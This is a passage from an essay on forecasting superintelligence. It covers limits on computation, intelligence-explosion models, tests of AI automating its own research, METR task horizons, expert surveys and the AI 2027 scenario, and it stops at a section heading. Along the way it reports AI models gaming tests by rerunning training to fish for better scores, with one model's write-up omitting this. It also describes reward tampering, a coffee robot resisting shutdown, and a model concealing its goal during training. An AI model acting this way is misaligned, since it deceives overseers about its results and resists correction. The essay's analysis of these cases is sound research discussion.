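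value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will do on it before the deadline. The last ratio is inverted because research has diminishing returns, so an extra year adds less to a problem that will get decades of work anyway. A few colleagues' median guesses for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make work on an early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work on a later one, even though the colleagues thought a later arrival was much more likely.

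The result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which guesses ran from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4 the answer falls to about 0.46, which favours later work. A second model, in which research attracts more research, gives 0.66. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that people might be neglecting the early case. He suspected that embarrassment was part of the reason, because someone who prepares for a 1% chance will probably look foolish afterwards.

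He counts anything up to 2035 as "soon", so anyone who now expects AGI by then expects what his colleagues thought unlikely. They have less need for a purely futurist approach, because today's systems are presumably closer to the dangerous ones and researchers can run experiments on them. That partly answers Peter's complaint, since it is now much clearer which software approaches work. But tests on today's models can't by themselves show whether a safety technique will still work on a far more capable system.

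## Reasoning from theory: limits, designs and thought experiments

People can sometimes prove things about a machine before it exists to be tested. For example, no future spacecraft will overtake a beam of light, however clever its designers. Writers on superintelligence have looked for such results in limits that apply to every system, designs that nobody can build yet, equations for growth, and thought experiments about ideal agents. The conclusions get less certain in roughly that order, but closer to what most people want to know, which is what a superintelligent machine would do.

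### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that even a superintelligence would face. They don't compare these limits with human ability, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Limit | Example | Room above people and their computers today |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light | Enormous |
| Real time | A five-year drug trial takes five years | None, unless a simulation can replace the trial |
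| Physical manipulation | Building a factory takes time and energy | Some |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures the atmosphere exactly | Little, where small errors grow quickly |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps | Depends on the problem |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop | None |

Physical limits leave the most room for improvement. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for one bit. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, chips could in principle become 200,000 times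 as efficient.

The limit on speed is further away still. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, shows that a device's energy E sets its maximum speed:

operations per second = 2E / (πħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule seconds. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, or very roughly 10^35 times the speed of an H100. Reaching that speed would require converting all of the matter to energy, which would make the device more like a bomb than a computer.

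Signals can also travel much faster in a machine than in a brain. A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 metres a second, so it takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of Switzerland could therefore send signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does. Delays become serious only in much larger machines. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives the example of a "Dyson Brain", a vast computer built around a star. A message would take 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit.

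Complexity can matter much sooner. Suppose a delivery firm wants the most valuable load for a van, and its program tries every combination of parcels. Each extra parcel doubles the number of combinations. If checking a combination took only one operation, an H100 running for a year could handle 74 parcels. Lloyd's kilogram of matter, about 10^35 times as fast, could handle only 193 in the same time. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvements in computers are not enough to overcome some problems.

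The firm doesn't have to try every combination, though, because it would be happy with a van 99% as valuable as the best one, which is far easier to find. Walsh accepts that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, but he expects some classes of problem to be too hard for even a superhuman intelligence to solve approximately. Many of these limits are also conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain problems of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

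The logical limits are theorems. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program, however much computing power it has, can always work out whether another program will eventually stop. As in the proof against a perfect universal predictor, a second program runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a superintelligence could presumably do so for many more.

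Chaos is the limit closest to present human ability. DeepMind's list includes the weather as something that may be impossible for anyone to simulate precisely enough, though it doesn't mention chaos by name. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate add only 20 days to the forecast, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A superintelligence could forecast better than every weather service and still be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

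Performance on some tasks has an upper limit. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, gives the example of checkers, which computers have solved, so nobody can play it better than existing programs do.

These limits mean that a superintelligence could not be all-knowing or all-powerful, but they are little help in predicting most of the abilities that people hope for or fear. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

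### Exploratory engineering

An engineer can sometimes show that a machine is possible before anyone has the tools to build it. K. Eric Drexler, who later proposed AI services as an alternative to a single superintelligence, called this exploratory engineering. Surf Wiki's *Exploratory engineering* defines it as designing and analysing detailed models of systems that cannot be built with current methods but seem clearly within the bounds of known science.

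The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for spaceflight. In 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, he published an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain:

gain in speed = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the fuelled rocket, and m₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would need to weigh about 12,000 kilograms at launch for every kilogram that reached orbit. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, which reduces the launch weight to about 8 kilograms. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend hydrogen and oxygen without building either rocket.

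Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) tried to do the same for AI in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, citing the scientists who studied spaceflight before Sputnik as a precedent. They argued that testing and formal proof, the usual methods of AI safety, apply only to particular systems that already exist. They wanted results about whole classes of future systems, so they used mathematical models based on AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises reward. No computer can run AIXI itself, but their results also hold for versions that a computer could run in principle.

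Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved in 2011 that several kinds of advanced agent would take direct control of their own inputs. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera detects no dirt could cover the camera. Rats behaved similarly in the 1950s when they could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. They kept pressing it and stopped eating. Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something that provides rewards more reliably.

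Hibbard found in 2012 that an agent can avoid this problem if it has some advance knowledge of its environment and a utility function that depends on its internal model of the world. A robot built this way rates outcomes by how clean the floor is according to that model, so covering the camera gains it nothing. As another remedy, Dewey proposed agents that learn from evidence what people value, though their designers would have to specify what counts as evidence.

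The analogy with rocketry is weaker than it looks, because there is no theory of intelligence comparable to Newton's laws of motion, which already described how rockets move when Tsiolkovsky derived his equation from them. The physicist Ganguli, in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes of AI that "we hardly understand how it works", although companies already sell it. Tsiolkovsky's equation also applies to every rocket, since every rocket has a mass and an exhaust. Ring and Orseau's theorems are just as certain, but they are about agents that maximise reward, and a future AI might not be one.

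Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching Drexler's idea and that some experts doubt approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI. They reply that a model can reveal a problem without being a good blueprint. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to describe the "confinement problem" of how to stop a program from leaking the information it handles, and computer security researchers then worked on it. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the theorems as warnings. A company that trains a system with rewards has good reason to check whether the system can tamper with those rewards, even if nobody can prove that it would.

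### The intelligence explosion as an equation

I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Whether it would depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one. A simple model puts that into a single number, r:

dA/dt = A^r

A is the ability of AI, starting at 1, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. If r is 1, doubling AI's ability doubles the speed of improvement. If r is 2, doubling the ability quadruples the speed, and if r is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%. When r is 1, the solution is A = e^t. For any other r it is

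A = (1 + (1 − r) × t)^(1 / (1 − r))

| r | Ability at t = 1 | At t = 5 | At t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | Infinite |
| 2 | Infinite | | |

Whenever r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and ability becomes infinite at t = 1 / (r − 1). Physics limits how fast any real machine can compute, so growth would have to slow down at some point. The equation doesn't show whether that point would be slightly above human ability or a billion times above it.

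The middle rows of the table show why the question is hard to settle with early data. At t = 1, the results for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by about a tenth, which is less than the likely error in any measurement of AI's ability. By t = 10, the result for r = 0.9 has grown about a thousandfold and the result for r = 1.1 is infinite. Genewein and colleagues give a similar warning about forces that speed research up and forces that slow it down. The difference between their growth rates matters greatly in the long run but is hard to measure at the start.

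### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume far too much growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent far more on research, whose productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty,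 because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

Diminishing returns are easy to add to the equation. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to A, but each further step takes A^d times as much effort. Then

dA/dt = A / A^d = A^(1 − d)

If d is above zero, r is less than 1 and there is no explosion. But better AI might also earn the money for more chips, which could run more AI researchers. If the number of researchers and the ability of each both grow in proportion to A, total effort grows as A², and r becomes 2 − d. An explosion then happens if d is below 1. Diminishing returns weaken the case for an explosion without refuting it, and Thorstad notes that some models that predict an explosion already include diminishing returns.

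He also argues that a single bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, can hold up the whole process, and that fast growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model of hyperbolic population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026, but there are now a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the units. Every extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

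Thorstad's strongest point is that those who predict rapid growth in machine intelligence must supply the evidence for it. David Chalmers, who argued that machines above human level would soon lead to superintelligence, assumed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported this by arguing that Turing could design a computer and an average person could not, though the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement.

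### Whether AI can do the research

An explosion driven by AI requires AI that can do most of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They gave each of two models that had never seen the method 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent a technique that would beat an older one. They scored each model by the share of the human method's gain that its technique achieved.

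GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35%, but its technique slowed training, and the improvement seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Sol's write-up didn't mention this. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

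This test covered only one invention, and it was hard to pass. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with the same computing budget wouldn't invent one worth publishing either. A fairer comparison would also give the task to several human teams. The test also doesn't measure r, because it shows how well AI does the research now, not how the speed of progress changes as AI improves.

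Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports a similar experiment in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the agents' research inadequate. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, doesn't believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

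AI research is already partly automated, though. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, argues that AI now does a major part of the work, because it writes much of the code and increasingly tests and checks it too. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes easy improvements from deep ones. An AI-assisted method made a piece of the code behind AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version, using a strategy that experts found similar to the best human ones "but executed better". People developed a deeper idea, a new training algorithm called Muon, which cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. If AI speeds up only the easier work, the harder work will increasingly determine how fast the field moves.

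### Thought experiments about ideal agents

In a thought experiment, a researcher can start with a goal and ask what a perfectly competent agent would do to achieve it. Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. To behave this way, it needs only a goal and the ability to plan, not a fear of death. The example shows that self-preservation could arise from a harmless instruction, but it can't show that any real machine will pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

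In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defends thought experiments as one source of evidence among several. He observes that AI systems often gain new abilities just by getting larger, without anyone designing those abilities. Someone who studies only current systems will miss the abilities that appear at the next size, but a thought experiment can sometimes anticipate them.

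*ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) presents a thought experiment. Suppose a system has picked up a goal of its own during training, and understands that its developers will change it if it behaves badly. It can best protect its goal by behaving well until training is over. Developers would then see the same good behaviour from this system as from one that shared their aims. No system in 2022 was known to do this, so extrapolating from the behaviour of existing systems would not have revealed the problem.

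In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives rough weights to the things people might use to predict future AI. Current AI systems get 4, complex systems such as ecosystems get 3, and thought experiments get 2. Six other comparisons total 1.7, including 0.3 for humans. Thought experiments therefore get about 19% of the total weight. Steinhardt could accept swapping the weights for current AI systems and thought experiments, but thinks nobody can defend a ratio as lopsided as 5 to 1 in either direction.

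The weights are less useful than the advice to use more than one source. One reader objected that the weights should depend on the question, since future systems may resemble people in some ways and not in others. Another, commenting on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, thought humans deserved far more weight, because people who expected AI to resemble a brain had correctly predicted that it would need a long education. Steinhardt answered that humans are a single example, while there are many complex systems to learn from.

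Thought experiments have a further weakness when the data don't fit them. If today's systems don't seek power, a supporter of the theory that sufficiently capable systems would do so can say that today's aren't capable enough yet. That may be true, but then the theory makes no prediction about today's systems, so their behaviour can't be evidence for or against it.

### The record of early theory

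Some predictions from theory are now old enough to compare with real systems.

| Prediction | Date | Systems of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will follow instructions literally and miss what people meant | 1960 | Mostly wrong |
| Machines that design better machines will cause an intelligence explosion | 1965 | Undecided |
| Programmers will hand-build a small "seed AI" that rewrites itself | 2001 | Wrong so far |
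| Machines will protect themselves in order to achieve their goals | 2008 | Seen in experiments |
| Reward-seeking agents will take control of their rewards | 2011 | Right in a milder form |
| Machines will understand what people meant but pursue something else | 2014 | Some support |

The predictions about rewards have held up best. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the records show that both models knew this would falsely inflate their scores. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the model sometimes cheats, according to OpenAI's own documentation. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, which tested whether models could speed up the training of an image classifier, describes Fable as state of the art at "specification gaming", or satisfying the wording of a task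 while defeating its purpose. But these models only exploited weak tests. Ring and Orseau proved something more extreme about their ideal agents, which would seize the reward signal itself and lose interest in everything else.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, as with Russell's coffee robot. AI agents did protect themselves in some of the experiments that Bengio and his colleagues cited in support of their "Scientist AI". Researchers set up those situations deliberately, so the results show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

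Theory was a much worse guide to how people would build AI. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program that people would design to understand and rewrite its own code. Today's leading systems instead come from training huge networks on human writing, and their developers can't fully explain how they work. According to a reader's summary under *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Yudkowsky later doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Turing came closer in 1950, when he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The self-improvement part of the seed AI idea could still come true, since AI now helps write the code for its successors.

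The idea that machines would take instructions literally has proved only partly right. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to the magic in fables, which grants exactly what someone asked for, with terrible results. Current models, however, are quite good at working out what people mean. A chatbot asked to "make everyone at the party smile" will probably suggest games rather than a way to physically force smiles. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human concepts, at least to some degree.

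Bostrom's 2014 version is harder to dismiss. He accepted that a superintelligence would probably understand what its designers had meant, but argued that it would care about this only if its goal required it to. Fable 5's repeated runs fit that description on a small scale, because the model knew the higher scores would be misleading and went ahead anyway. If this is the usual pattern, teaching machines to understand people better won't be enough to make them do what people want.

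Six predictions are too few to show how reliable theory is, and anyone who picks them now already knows how they turned out. They do suggest that theorists have been better at finding ways for a goal to go wrong than at predicting how machines would work. Most also came without a probability or a deadline, so nobody can score them like weather forecasts.

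## Reasoning from evidence: trends, expert forecasts and scenarios

Theories about superintelligence rarely include a date for its arrival, but a government deciding how soon to act needs at least a rough one. Forecasters have tried to estimate dates using past trends, expert opinion, and scenarios that describe one possible future month by month. Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested all three methods.

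### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new method reaches the same score with half the computing, the effect is the same as doubling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth from three trends of the past decade:

1.5 (computing per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

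They round this down to 10, which gives a factor of 10^10, or 10 billion, over ten years. The total is very sensitive to each number.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's rounded figure | 10 | 10 billion |
| The same figure before rounding | 11.25 | 32 billion |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 | 33 trillion |
| Spending only doubles each year | 9 | 3.5 billion |
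| Hardware stops improving | 7.5 | 560 million |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75 | 550,000 |

The sixfold rate is a newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite. Choosing it over the threefold rate makes the ten-year total a thousand times larger. Even small changes matter. If spending doubles each year instead of growing 2.5 times, the total falls by a factor of nine.

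Growth in spending is the trend least likely to last. If spending grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would multiply by about 9,500. At that rate, if companies spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year, they would be spending more than $100 trillion a year, roughly the world's annual output, in under six years.

Genewein and colleagues accept that spending may slow, but calculate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a given task at least fourfold each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could afford a run like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, even if the best AI never became more capable.

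### Why compute doesn't convert directly into capability

Ten billion times as much effective compute doesn't necessarily make an AI ten billion times as capable. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in ability. Ability grows exponentially too if it rises in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open which will happen. Researchers can predict how some test scores rise with compute, but only over a limited range.

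It isn't clear what counts as "an equal step in ability". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which one degree is always the same amount of heat. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that, in his own forecasts, he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

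Effective compute has the same problem. The claim that a new algorithm does "the same thing" with a third of the computing depends on the test chosen to define "the same". The threefold figure comes from work on recognising images, and work on language found similar results. An algorithm three times as efficient at those tasks may be no better at choosing which experiment to run.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

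METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the "50% time horizon", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 40-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a human expert 40 hours, however long the model itself takes.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and then fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

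P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, h is the horizon, meaning the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the horizon for 80% success is a quarter of the horizon for 50% success, so a 40-hour horizon at 50% becomes 10 hours at 80%.

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

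A doubling every 210 days multiplies task length by a little over 3 in a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year throughout, as DeepMind's estimate implies, the same growth in compute has recently produced much more growth in task length than it used to. Forecasters therefore cannot predict future task lengths from projected compute alone.

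The horizons themselves are uncertain. In March 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had very few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. The November update added longer tasks, but in its title Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

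The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time also matters more for forecasting dates. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would go from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a working year, in 20 months. If today's horizon were 17 hours rather than 40, that would add about four months, whereas a return to the old doubling time would add more than a year and a half.

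However, multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked on the chart.

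### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's chart mostly covers software tasks, where a computer can check the answer. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

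The gap also appears in companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do internally. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew equally fast, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

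Epoch AI tried leading models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is only one employer, but the result is a reminder that a model can finish a week-long programming task and still not be ready to take over anybody's job.

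### Past predictions by experts

Experts can consider things a trend line leaves out, but their record on AI is poor. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected in 1970 to see a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would exist by around 2010. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) collects only failed predictions, including these, so it can't be used to estimate how often experts are right.

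In a more systematic study in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts.

This pattern suggests that people weren't responding to evidence about the technology. If they had been, the expected date would have stayed roughly fixed as the years passed. A forecast of 15 to 25 years is also convenient for the forecaster, because it is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that few people will check it.

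A forecast in that suspicious range can still be right. In 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, which was 17 years ahead and in the middle of the range. His forecast looks much more plausible now than it did then.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveying thousands of researchers avoids relying on a few famous optimists. AI Impacts published the largest such survey in January 2024, with 2,778 respondents who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Its results are now dated, but they show how much a forecast depends on the question asked.

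Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones gives the median date as 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour. Their median date was 2116.

These answers can't both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference, because the occupation question also concerned what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. Perhaps "every task" sounds like a list of technical problems, while "every occupation" makes people picture a particular nurse or judge. The wording moved the median date by 69 years, so the medians are poor evidence of when the machines will arrive.

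The next survey was also inaccurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems. According to Todd, their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

### Forecasting panels

Panels ask for short-range numerical forecasts, which anyone can check within a year or two. Todd belongs to LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. In October 2026 he scored many of the panel's forecasts, along with his own.

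| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

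Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the two tests. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. One likely reason for the superforecasters' error is that good forecasters usually expect an unusual trend to return to normal, and the trend in AI progress didn't.

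Checking the forecasts in October makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were, because by then a forecast for the end of December can already have proved too low, but hardly any can have proved too high. Still, the errors on mathematics are too large to explain that way. The forecasters underestimated what AI could do much more than how quickly it would change the economy. Most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

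### Legg and Hassabis

In the second half of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He also proposed an "Einstein test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

Digg reports that on November 25 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and gave 65% as a provisional figure. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

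Hassabis's date is later than Legg's, but the two may not disagree. Legg's minimal AGI is set at the level of an ordinary adult, while almost no human could pass Hassabis's Einstein test. A system could meet Legg's standard in 2027 and Hassabis's in 2029. Both men have seen unreleased models, so their opinions are worth more than most, but they also work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI.

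### How AI 2027 was written and what happened next

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story with numerical estimates. They started with the period up to mid-2025, wrote each following period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trends, expert feedback and war games, and later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events.

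The title *AI 2027* refers to the year the team considered most likely for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians were later. The most likely single year can have less than half the probability, for instance if 2027 gets 20% and the rest is spread over the decades after it. Many readers still took the title as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Scott Alexander, one of the team, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

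Critics mostly objected to the model behind the dates, which extrapolated METR's task lengths and allowed them to grow faster than exponentially. With such growth, the measured starting point can have very little influence on the forecast. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. An AI system with a one-hour horizon would reach a working year, 11 doublings away, in 27 months. One with a horizon 64 times shorter would need only 6 months more, compared with 24 more if the horizon doubled steadily every 4 months.

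The team has since accepted several criticisms. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge that a graph they had shared contained an error and showed task lengths growing too fast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which horizon, if any, would amount to fully automated coding. In December 2025 the team replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecast moved back largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

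Kokotajlo's median dates moved later and then earlier again. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for all AI research.

| When he forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
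| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's horizons and to an impressive new model, Claude Opus 4.6. By August the team preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

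months to go = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift of an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, which gives 5 × log₂ 19 = 21 months, or May 2028. But nobody knows today's uplift. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4, which is probably too high. Setting u to 1.2 gives 33 months, and setting it to 4 gives 13.

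### A comparison with events

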